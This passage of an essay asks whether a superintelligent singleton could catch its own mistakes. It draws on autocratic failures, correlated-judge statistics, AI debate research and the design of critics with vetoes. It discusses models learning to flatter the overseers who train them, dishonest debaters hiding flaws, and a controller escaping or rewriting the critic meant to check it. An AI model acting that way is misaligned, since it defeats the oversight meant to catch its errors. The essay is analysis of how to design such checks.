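Foreign science helped to end this, but slowly. Western geneticists protested in 1948 without effect. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in Britain, and American farmers were already growing hybrid maize whose high yields came from methods Lysenko opposed. Soviet physicists read the foreign journals and sheltered genetic research in their own institutes. The state could not easily punish them, because it needed them to build nuclear weapons. In 1955 about 300 scientists signed a letter against Lysenko.

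Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, protected Lysenko, who lost control of Soviet genetics only after Khrushchev's colleagues removed Khrushchev from power in October 1964. The decisive event was therefore a change of leader. Soviet biologists then adopted knowledge that foreign scientists had already developed and shown to work. A singleton that had suppressed genetics throughout its domain would have had to rediscover it.

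Foreign contact can spread errors as well as correct them. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese farmers planted seeds far too close together, partly because of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theory that plants of the same species do not compete. A world of many states is therefore safer only if some of them are free to disagree.

### The trouble with choosing disasters

These two cases are famous because they ended badly. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper on how dictators make bad decisions, also uses the Great Leap and Pol Pot's collectivisation in Cambodia as examples. Such cases show how an unchecked government can go wrong, but not how often. Suppose 10 of 200 autocracies and 5 of 100 democracies had suffered a disaster. A list of disasters would contain twice as many autocracies as democracies, although the rate was 5 percent for both.

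The record is biased in the other direction too. It cannot include a government that destroyed everything within reach, because nobody would be left to describe it. Every dictatorship in the record also had neighbours, who limited the damage or helped repair it. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns came closer to isolation than most. From the 1630s the government restricted foreign contact to a few supervised channels, and the country had more than two centuries of internal peace. It also had several severe famines, and it fell so far behind in military technology that it could not resist the American warships that arrived in 1853. Falling behind in weapons would not have harmed a country without neighbours, so this example favours isolation more than it may seem to.

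### Does democracy prevent famine?

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He reasoned in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that a government that must win elections has a strong motive to prevent mass starvation, and that a free press tells it when people are going hungry. He mainly compared China during its famine of 1958–61 with India, which has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. He also cited a 1962 speech in which Mao admitted that without democracy leaders do not know what is happening below them.

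Whether Amartya Sen is right that functioning democracies don't have famines depends on what counts as a famine and what counts as a functioning democracy. Estimates of deaths from the 1966–67 drought in the Indian state of Bihar range from very few to many thousands. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when perhaps 250,000 people starved in the south. Hunger also killed people, though far fewer, under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders reply that Sudan was fighting a civil war and denied the southern victims any political voice. This is reasonable, but if every democracy that allows a famine stops counting as a functioning one, no evidence could refute the claim.

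Some of the evidence also comes from very few events. Meng and colleagues estimate that famines killed about 70 million people in the twentieth century, and that over 60 percent of those deaths occurred in economies without markets. China's famine alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the total. Those economies were also dictatorships, so these figures are not enough to separate the effect of central planning from that of silencing the press.

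Democracies are much less reliable at preventing slow harm. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that India had nearly four million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's ordinary death rate. Every eight years or so, these extra deaths exceeded their estimate of the toll of China's famine. Elections and newspapers seem to work best against disasters that are sudden and easy to see. A singleton without them would lack that protection, but even with them it might not catch a gradual mistake.

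### Autocracies vary more

Economic growth gives a broader test because researchers can compare all governments, including those without famous disasters. Besley and Kudamatsu (2007), in *Making Autocracy Work*, studied political regimes that lasted at least five years and found more very good and more very bad growth rates among autocracies than among democracies. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, found the same pattern in data from more than 180 political units going back to 1789, both between countries and within them over time.

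*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, 2025) describes the "autocratic gamble" as one of the most firmly established facts in the field. Unchecked rule does not reliably fail, since China, Indonesia, Singapore and South Korea all grew rapidly during long periods of autocracy in the late twentieth century.

A wider spread in growth rates makes extreme outcomes more likely even if the average is the same. Suppose growth averages 2 percent a year under both systems, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points under democracy and 3 under autocracy, and follows a normal distribution. The chance that a country's economy shrinks by more than 4 percent a year is then about 1 in 30,000 under democracy and 1 in 44 under autocracy. The chance that it grows by more than 8 percent rises by the same amount. These risks can be spread across many countries, but not in a world run by a singleton,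 which gets only one draw from the distribution.

Part of the spread seems to come from individual rulers. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office, because the timing of their deaths usually has nothing to do with the economy. Growth changed after these deaths, most strongly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. The results imply that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

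Good leaders are much harder to identify. Easterly (2011) points out in *Benevolent Autocrats* that growth varies enormously within a single leader's time in office, so a dictator credited with a boom may simply have been lucky. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. Some of the reported growth may not be real. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official figures with satellite images of night-time lights and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent.

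Besley and Kudamatsu also argue that successful autocracies have a group of insiders who can remove a bad leader without losing power themselves. Insiders who expect to lose power along with the leader will keep even a terrible one. As this theory predicts, leaders changed more often in the successful autocracies than in the others. *The Personalist Penalty* reports that, in data sets where autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, the gap is concentrated in regimes where one person or a small elite holds power.

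A singleton ruled by one mind resembles those personalist regimes. One made up of many agents who could replace their leader would be more like the successful autocracies. But those autocracies had foreign competitors, and South Korea's generals also faced a hostile North Korea. Nobody knows whether insiders would still remove a mediocre leader if they had no competitors.

### Would a world government decay?

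In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that a world government might slowly decay. He observes that biospheres and competitive industries improve over time because new organisms and firms replace old ones. Individual organisms, firms, software systems, legal codes and empires tend to become rigid, and most eventually die. A world government might be more like one ageing firm than like an industry.

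Software is his clearest example. Each change tends to connect parts that used to be separate, which makes later changes harder. Engineers can tidy the structure for a while, but they nearly always end up replacing a large system with one written from scratch. The emperor Justinian similarly tidied Roman law by simplifying it. A world government has nobody outside it who could build a replacement government.

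*The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), a study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues that Hanson later linked to, found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off. A singleton would have a chance of lasting for ever only if its risk of ending fell towards zero. But some premodern states ended because a neighbour conquered them, and ageing might weaken a state without ending it if there is nobody to invade. Hanson also cites evidence that a firm's risk of dying stays constant as it ages.

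He presents decay as a risk to investigate, and asks whether a world government could avoid it by staying simple and modular. A superintelligence might do this more easily than a government of people, since it could redesign its own code whenever the code became tangled. Each redesign would carry the dangers of self-modification, which are greatest in a rewrite from scratch.

Decay can also help by ending a harmful government. In Overcoming Bias' *World Government*, Hanson worries that a harmful world government could preserve itself because it faces no outside threats, unless it decayed quickly enough. His later Overcoming Bias post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, describes how competence could prolong a government's mistake. He imagines a world run by futarchy, a system he invented in which voters choose a measurable goal and betting markets choose the policies expected to achieve it. If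 the goal were for the government to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents, the government might suppress every rival while the population comfortably shrank towards extinction.

### Which causes would carry over

A singleton would share some of the conditions that made these governments fail, but not others. No outsider could replace it or help it, and Bostrom listed both as correctives. China and the Soviet Union did have outside help. China bought foreign grain in 1961, and Soviet biologists caught up by reading foreign work.

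The problem of measures becoming targets would probably also carry over to a world run by one superintelligence. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Grain reports are an example. Any controller that directs millions of subordinate systems needs some measure of their performance. If it uses that measure to decide which systems to reward or keep, they will learn to raise their scores by whatever means work.

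Developers train language models partly on human approval, and the models often learn to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models because it made the model too eager to agree with users. A singleton that trained its advisers on its own approval could likewise teach them to flatter it, and they would then tell it that its plans were good whether or not they were.

It is harder to judge whether a superintelligence would be prone to motivated belief. Stalin had a political reason to want Lysenko to be right. A machine need not have pride or an ideology, but a system that learns to predict what it will be rewarded for, as in Ring and Orseau's models, may come to prefer favorable evidence. Keeping the system's beliefs separate from its goals would remove much of this danger.

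Ignorance and limited attention should matter less under a superintelligence than under a human government. In 1959 the Chinese government could not find out quickly what each region had harvested, and no leader could have read all the reports. A superintelligence could measure the crops by satellite and change every quota the same day, which would have prevented the mechanism described in the table.

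Fear matters here only because it stops people from reporting bad news. Selection can have the same effect among a machine's subordinates, even if they feel no fear. Suppose a singleton resets any subordinate whose reports contradict its theory, because it assumes the subordinate has drifted. After enough resets, only subordinates that agree with the theory will remain.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* describes a vicious circle that depends more directly on fear. Repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but makes losing power more dangerous. The dictator then chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, and they make worse decisions. A singleton secure against rebellion would have no such motive unless it worried enough about the loyalty of its own parts.

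Struggles over succession have ruined many states, and a machine that never died would avoid them. But a change of leader can also allow errors to be corrected. Soviet biology began to recover from Lysenkoism after Stalin's death and finished recovering after Khrushchev's fall. A singleton ruled by the same mind for a million years would have no such opportunities unless it created them.

### AI and the information problem of autocrats

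*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that better machines could deepen an autocrat's ignorance rather than cure it. It treats governments as systems that act, observe the result and adjust. Democracies get feedback from votes, protests and the press. Autocracies suppress most of this feedback, so their leaders are tempted to use machine learning to find out what people think.

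The ruler's beliefs shape what the system measures and what it learns from. If police arrest people from a group they distrust, a program that learns from the arrest records who is dangerous will recommend more arrests in that group. Democracies make this mistake too, but there the victims can complain publicly. In an autocracy, algorithms may reproduce officials' prejudices with nobody else able to point them out. Farrell and colleagues think the ruler could then see his own opinions in the system's output and take them for data.

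Officials in unchecked governments have also manipulated the numbers. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a good online system for reporting diseases. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities did not use the system because their incentives discouraged it, and they punished a doctor who had raised the alarm.

*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023) welcomes work by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who had independently reached a similar conclusion and tested it against quantitative data. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that people who fear punishment hide what they think, so the more repressive a government is, the less useful information its data contain. More computing power does not recover the missing information.

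Others expect AI to help autocrats more than it misleads them. According to Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, it helps rulers deal with disloyal agents and costs less than older methods of surveillance. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, raises the same possibility, since a ruler could rely on a machine instead of people with their own interests, though the discussion there includes doubts that this is the full story. Lian's article *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026), summarised on the Journal of Democracy's page *Jie (Jason) Lian*, replies that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because the people who carry out a regime's orders can shirk or refuse. A singleton with machines to enforce its decisions would not face this resistance, so it would lack another check on its mistakes.

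Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that neither better AI nor more processing power can remove the errors in prediction. If a program is 99 percent accurate and looks for ten dangerous people among a million, it will catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the government raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, it will miss real threats.

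The program's false alarms outnumber the real cases because its error rate is much higher than the share of people who are dangerous. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent person in ten million, nearly everyone it flagged would be a real threat. A superintelligence might achieve this for dangers it understands well. But a singleton checking its own subsystems for corrupted goals would be looking for something even rarer. If one version in a million is corrupt and the test wrongly flags one sound version in a thousand, there will be about a thousand false alarms for each real case, and the singleton might start to ignore the alarms.

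The other two limits that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe are that people change their behaviour to avoid detection and adjust figures to satisfy their superiors. People would have less reason to do either under a benevolent singleton, but it would still have to know what they want, and anyone who depends on it completely may hesitate to complain.

Autocracies today have a partial remedy for their lack of honest data. Yang and Margaret Roberts point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that information from democracies improves the AI that authoritarian states use for repression. A government can therefore silence its own people and still learn from what foreigners say freely. A singleton would have no foreigners to learn from, because everyone would live under its rule.

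## Dissent, red teams and diversity inside a singleton

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies inside itself, and that a machine singleton might increase its internal diversity with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants of a design and keep the successful ones. Critics within the singleton might then help make up for the lack of outside ones.

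### What an internal ecology could correct

Several correctives that work between countries, such as emigration and the example of better-run neighbours, could also work between societies under one ruler. The singleton could also limit the damage from its mistakes by trying changes in one place first. Suppose a new farming method has a 10 percent chance of ruining the soil. If the singleton introduces it everywhere at once, it has a 10 percent chance of losing the whole harvest. If it first tries the method for a few decades in one of twenty equal regions, it risks only a twentieth of the harvest.

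China's recovery from famine shows that regional experiments can find workable policies, but that a central government can still block them. In 1961 the province of Anhui let households farm their own plots, and local officials reported better harvests. Mao condemned the practice the next year, and it ended. In 1978 some farmers in Anhui secretly divided their collective's land again. This time national leaders came to tolerate it, and within about six years nearly all Chinese farmland was under household contracts.

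An ecology of societies can test policies that differ between them, but not a policy that the singleton must choose for its whole domain, such as how much sunlight to block, because that choice affects every society at once. The societies might also all hold the same false belief. Bostrom notes that a singleton could form because all advanced cultures come to accept the same values, and cultures that had converged that far might also hold the same beliefs about physics.

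Societies inside a singleton also cannot replace or outlast it if it guards its position. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that would watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building one of similar strength or leaving to settle empty space. Its subjects could set a good example but could not act on it against the ruler's wishes.

Brin (2022) expects more from internal critics, because people are "avid at pointing out each other's" delusions even when they miss their own. Brin's *Disputation Arenas* compares these critics to T cells, the immune cells that patrol the body. Each kind watches for a different threat, so if one misses a problem, another may catch it.

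The immune system destroys most maturing T cells that react strongly to the body's own tissue. A society's critics, however, are most useful when they attack the society's own mistakes. If a singleton removed every critic hostile to its plans, the remaining critics could oppose only outsiders, which a singleton does not have.

### How many judges a thousand copies make

Brin's argument depends on different minds having different delusions. Suppose n judges each estimate some quantity, such as the danger of an experiment. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

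σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent judges, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. Correlated judges are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A thousand copies with ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3, independent judges. Adding more copies never raises the effective number above 1/ρ.

| Correlation between judges | 10 judges | 1,000 judges | Unlimited judges |
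|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When the correlation ρ between judges' errors is 0.3, going from ten judges to a thousand adds less than one effective judge. Reducing ρ to 0.1 triples the maximum number of effective judges. Today's language models share many of their errors even when different companies build them, so a singleton should not assume that the correlation between its copies' errors is low.

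In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the jury theorem. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, approaching certainty. When each juror is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time in a jury of 11 and 98 percent in a jury of 101. But when each juror is right only 40 percent of the time, adding jurors makes the majority less accurate, and a jury of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time. Adding judges would therefore make a singleton more likely to reach the wrong answer on questions where its whole science is wrong.

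Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, extended the theorem to jurors whose votes are correlated. Juries still approach certainty of deciding correctly as they grow if the average correlation is small enough, and free speech may help to keep it small. Kaniovski (2008) showed that, for one family of juries, positive correlation makes a jury less competent, and adding jurors can lower its competence until the jury passes a certain size.

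How well a vote works depends on more than the correlation between judges. Suppose each judge is right 90 percent of the time and ρ is 0.3. In one case, all the judges repeat a single judge's answer on a random 30 percent of questions and answer independently on the rest. The majority vote of a very large panel is then wrong 3 percent of the time. In another case, 27 percent of questions are hard, and each judge independently gets 37 percent of the hard ones wrong and none of the others. The majority vote of a very large panel then almost never errs. The figure of 3.3 judges is therefore exact for an average of estimates but only a rough guide to a vote.

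If every juror studies the same evidence, adding jurors can raise the jury's accuracy only up to the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the scientific record misleads its readers on one question in a thousand, a million judges who all read it will get that question wrong.

A singleton could also change how it counts its controllers' votes. Guillermo Owen argued in 1986 that when jurors within a group are correlated, a vote by groups can be more accurate than a direct vote. If 980 of a thousand controllers share one design and two other designs have ten copies each, the first design wins every direct vote. Giving each design one vote would let the other two outvote it. This would improve decisions only if the rarer designs are about as competent as the common one.

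### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page are often cited for the claim that diverse groups beat groups of experts. In 2004 they simulated solvers looking for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths and moved whenever one of its steps led to a higher value. When it got stuck, the next solver in its group took over. Groups of ten randomly chosen solvers reached 94.5 on average, compared with 92.6 for groups of the ten best individual solvers. The best solvers had similar step lengths and tended to get stuck in the same places.

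Hong and Page also proved a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a random group from a large enough pool will beat a group of the pool's best members. The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in 2014, pointing out that its assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. The pool is filled by drawing repeatedly from a limited set of types, so when it is large enough, its best members are all copies of the same solver. The random group contains every type, and the theorem assumes that any answer short of the best can be improved by at least one type. She also thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity. In 2019 Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the result depends on the kind of problem. When neighbouring points on the ring had related values, so that skill on one problem carried over to the next, the best solvers could outperform the random ones.

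Thompson's criticism is a serious objection to using the theorem in hiring, because the best human experts are not clones. A singleton's copies may well be clones, so the theorem describes its situation better than a company's. If a thousand identical planners get stuck, they will all get stuck at the same point, and one different planner might get them past it.

In Hong and Page's model, solvers recognise a better answer as soon as one of them finds it. A singleton can't do this when a critic warns that an experiment would be fatal, because they disagree about whether it would be. Diversity is therefore most useful for finding errors that anyone can confirm once they see them, such as a bug or a missing term in an equation.

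### Critics who are told to disagree

If a singleton has no natural dissenters, it could appoint one. Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, traces the devil's advocate to Pope Sixtus V, who created the position in the late sixteenth century. The holder argued against proposed saints. A red team does a similar job by attacking an organisation's plans or defences as an opponent would.

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment on whether appointed dissent works as well as real dissent. Participants considered how much compensation somebody should receive, and saw arguments that they believed came from other members of their group but that the experimenters had written. Each participant was told that two others also favoured a low payment. A third, person B, either agreed or argued for a high payment. Some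 participants believed that this was person B's real opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked person B to play devil's advocate. Person B's arguments were the same in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed when they faced a genuine dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate, whose real opinion matched the role, contradicted it or was unknown. The genuine dissenter produced better results than all three. Even an advocate known to believe the argument did worse, which suggests that the assignment itself weakened the effect. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and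 Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

Appointed dissent seems better than none but worse than genuine dissent, at least in laboratory tasks. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on a single expert's recommendation. Varol (2018) therefore goes too far in concluding that appointing a devil's advocate doesn't work.

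Appointed critics have another weakness, which would affect machines as well as people. If a critic has to object to every plan, its objections don't help listeners tell bad plans from good ones. Suppose one plan in a hundred contains a serious mistake. After such a critic objects, the chance of a mistake is still 1 percent. If the critic is free to agree, and objects to 80 percent of the bad plans but only 5 percent of the good ones, an objection raises the chance to about 14 percent, which gives listeners more reason to stop.

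### Fifty years of an official dissenter

Israel has run one of the longest trials of an appointed critic. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. The Agranat Commission (1974) mainly blamed the director of military intelligence and the head of his research department, the only body in the country doing intelligence research. Analysts had assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power and that Syria would not attack without Egypt, and they explained away evidence to the contrary.

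Oren, in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*, contrasts this with the lesson the United States drew from Pearl Harbor. The Americans blamed separate agencies for failing to combine what they knew, and created the Central Intelligence Agency, whereas the Israelis blamed one overbearing agency for drowning out sceptics. A singleton would be well placed to combine what it knows but badly placed to avoid drowning out sceptics.

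Israel gave agencies outside military intelligence their own analysts and set up a devil's advocate office within it. According to Kuperwasser's *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), experienced officers whom the analysts respected wrote papers against the official assessments and sent them directly to the director and all major decision makers. They also examined unlikely changes for the worse. Any analyst could write a "different opinion" memo without criticism from senior officers, though few did. Kuperwasser, who had been responsible for the national intelligence assessment until the year before, credited these tools with keeping a military organisation open to diverse views.

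By 2023 the office consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). Israel's leaders believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted quiet, but the head of the office argued that it would soon start a confrontation. He put this in writing on 21 and 26 September, repeated it in a speech, and presented it to the director of military intelligence on 27 September. Hamas attacked ten days later and killed about 1,200 people. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger office would have persuaded anyone.

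Genuine dissenters fared no better. A signals intelligence unit member known as V warned that Hamas was practising for a large attack, and a senior officer replied that this sounded imaginary. A commander threatened to court-martial a border sentry if she kept talking about what he considered nonsense. The chief of staff ordered a review that questioned the prevailing view, but only on the morning of the attack.

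The famous failures of 1973 and 2023 don't show how often the office succeeded, because mistakes it prevented would attract little attention. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 history of the office, reports the history's view that a critic succeeds by making analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, whether or not the critic turns out to be right. The history also describes a paradox in the office's position, since it takes its authority from the system it challenges, and finds that the office worked best when the director trusted its head. A singleton would probably trust a critic least when they disagreed most strongly, which is when it might most need to listen.

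The agencies also resisted stronger checks. They threatened to isolate the intelligence adviser that the Agranat Commission had proposed, and prime ministers did not want a go-between. Roll's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?* blames institutional resistance and a lack of political resolve for the failure of later reforms.

In October 2026 the army's chief of staff gave V a certificate of appreciation, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). Ynetnews' *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure* reports that military intelligence says it now scrutinizes itself daily and gives minority assessments more prominence. This is the army's account of its own reform, and a new surprise would be a better test of it.

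### Debate between AI models

Researchers have tried to build dissent into AI systems more directly. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI safety via debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. A judge who could not check a whole problem could still follow one line of argument.

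In their first test, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, the judge was right 59 percent of the time. When two debaters took turns revealing pixels that supported their own answers, it was right 89 percent of the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported a more realistic test in 2024. Two language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and the judge could not read the whole story. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without one. Weaker language models as judges were right 76 percent of the time after a debate and 48 percent without one.

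Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges did better with debate than alone on questions about texts that only the debaters had read. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge already had the relevant information. Judges also did consistently better with debate than with a single AI adviser arguing for an answer that might be wrong. This suggests that when an adviser argues for an answer before a singleton's judges, another should argue against it.

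A dishonest debater may also hide a mistake by breaking a false claim into so many plausible steps that its opponent knows the argument must contain a flaw but can't find it, as Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A false safety case for a physics experiment could have this form even if nobody intended to deceive.

In another kind of debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers, with no separate judge. Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li tested this on seven benchmarks in 2025 and found that a simple majority vote accounted for most of the improvement. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that discussion alone does not raise a model's expected accuracy. Suppose instead that three models always adopt the answer most of them started with. If each is independently right 70 percent of the time, discussion raises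 their accuracy to 78 percent, but a vote would have done the same. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, their accuracy falls to 35 percent, and whenever the majority starts out wrong, no model still supports the right answer after the discussion.

Identical models have the least to gain from debating each other. Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu showed in 2024 that similar models tend to settle on the majority's opinion, and that misconceptions from shared training can survive the debate. In 2025 Hangfan Zhang and colleagues compared five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that they often did no better than a vote among several answers from one model, although mixing different models improved them.

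But mixing models does not always help. In the same year, Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield found that discussion could lower the accuracy of mixed groups, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Models often gave up correct answers to agree with a mistaken peer. Newer models may be less easily swayed. The two results are compatible because a different model brings different knowledge and different mistakes, and discussion can spread either.

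The most successful debates made the opponents keep disagreeing. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, one debater always had to defend a wrong answer, and neither could concede. Nemeth found that such appointed dissent works less well than sincere dissent among people, but here it helped the judges find the truth. However, the debaters could quote a text that contained the answers, and a singleton's debaters would have no such text for an experiment that nobody has run.

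### What a real check would need

A critic needs a different origin from the singleton to notice mistakes that the singleton cannot see. A critic that the singleton designed might inherit its assumptions, so preserving existing diversity would be easier than creating it. When a singleton forms, there may still be AI systems from several companies and countries, as well as people who disagree with all of them. The singleton could keep some of these systems running, but they would gradually fall behind, and updating them from the singleton's own knowledge would make them more like it.

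The critic also needs its own telescopes, laboratories and access to raw data, and the freedom to choose what to measure. If it reads only the controller's summaries, it can check the reasoning but not the facts. Even with its own data, the critic and the controller might both lack evidence about conditions that have never occurred.

The controller must also be unable to rewrite the critic. *AGI and Lock-in* describes remedies for drift, such as resetting AI systems or changing their design, but these would silence a correct critic as easily as a corrupted one. The critic's budget would need protection too, because a government can let such an office shrink without abolishing it, as Israel did with its devil's advocate office.

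Finally, the critic needs the power to halt an action, at least for a time. The head of the Israeli office had access to the director and used it, but this didn't stop anything.

### Advice or a second power

These requirements lead to a dilemma. If the controller can overrule the critic, the critic can only advise. If the controller cannot, the singleton may no longer have a single decision-maker, and the critic may become able to cause a disaster itself.

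Advice can still be valuable, because a singleton that cares about its domain has every reason to want to know that an experiment is fatal, whereas a dictator may not want to hear that a policy has failed. If a critic points out an overflowing counter, the controller can check the code and fix it. Advice helps least when the controller examines the objection and still disagrees, so it protects better against oversights than against mistaken convictions, and mistaken convictions are more dangerous when the first error is fatal.

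A singleton can have a binding internal check and remain a singleton, because it does not have to be a single mind. A country is still one country when its courts can strike down laws. Similarly, a controller and a critic that divided authority under a fixed constitution could together form the highest agency, and no outsider could threaten either of them.

The danger that the critic itself causes a disaster depends on what it can do. Suppose the controller has a chance p per century of attempting a fatal action, and the critic would fail to stop a fraction m of such attempts. If the critic has its own chance e per century of causing a catastrophe, the total hazard is

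pm + e

If the hazard without a critic is p, adding one improves safety only if e, the hazard it adds, is below p(1 − m), the hazard it removes. If p is one in 10,000 and the critic stops half of the fatal attempts, e must be below one in 20,000. A critic with its own armies or giant accelerators might not meet that condition. A critic that could only refuse permission would have a much smaller e, though a refusal could also be fatal, for example if it blocked repairs to a system that kept the climate stable.

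### A veto on acts that nobody can undo

People already let one person block some of their most dangerous decisions. Two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile from a silo, so either can prevent the launch. In October 1962 the Soviet submarine B-59 was carrying a nuclear torpedo when American ships forced it to the surface. According to the best-known account, the captain wanted to fire, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, objected. Historians dispute how close the crew came to firing. Arkhipov had served in the same navy as the captain and had much the same information, so even a similar mind can sometimes be a useful check if it makes its own judgement.

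A singleton could require a critic's approval for a short list of irreversible actions, such as experiments that create conditions unknown in nature, and leave the controller free to do everything else. This would work only if the controller could not build a second machine that runs without the critic's approval. The critic would therefore need to inspect factories and energy supplies, which is feasible if the dangerous machines must be as large as a planet but much harder if they fit in a laboratory.

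Someone would also have to decide which actions belong on the list. If the controller decides, it can classify a dangerous machine as routine, perhaps in good faith. If the critic decides, it can extend its veto to almost any action, because nearly every action has some permanent effect. Physical limits, such as a maximum energy in a given volume, leave less room for interpretation but cover only the dangers that their authors foresaw. The list must also include changes to the critic, because otherwise the controller could remove the veto and then act.

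A critic with a permanent veto could refuse to approve an urgent action until the controller gave it something in return. It could also be too cautious and block a valuable technology for ever. A temporary veto would reduce both problems. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop the elected chamber from eventually passing them. A singleton with a long future could accept even a very long delay. The delay would be useful only if somebody used it to learn more, so the critic should have the right to make its own measurements before the veto expires. Emergencies such as an approaching asteroid would need an exception, but a controller that can declare an emergency could use that power to escape the veto.

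The controller must also respect the critic's veto when it most wants to override it. Before any dispute, a system that knows it can be wrong has good reason to bind itself. During a dispute, it will think the critic is mistaken and the veto is preventing something valuable. It will not keep its promises then unless it values keeping them, so the veto may have to be physically enforced. But a later version of the controller may be far more capable than the one that built the physical safeguards. The critic and its defences would have to improve at the same pace, and if the critic and the controller keep learning from the same discoveries, they may gradually come to make the same mistakes.
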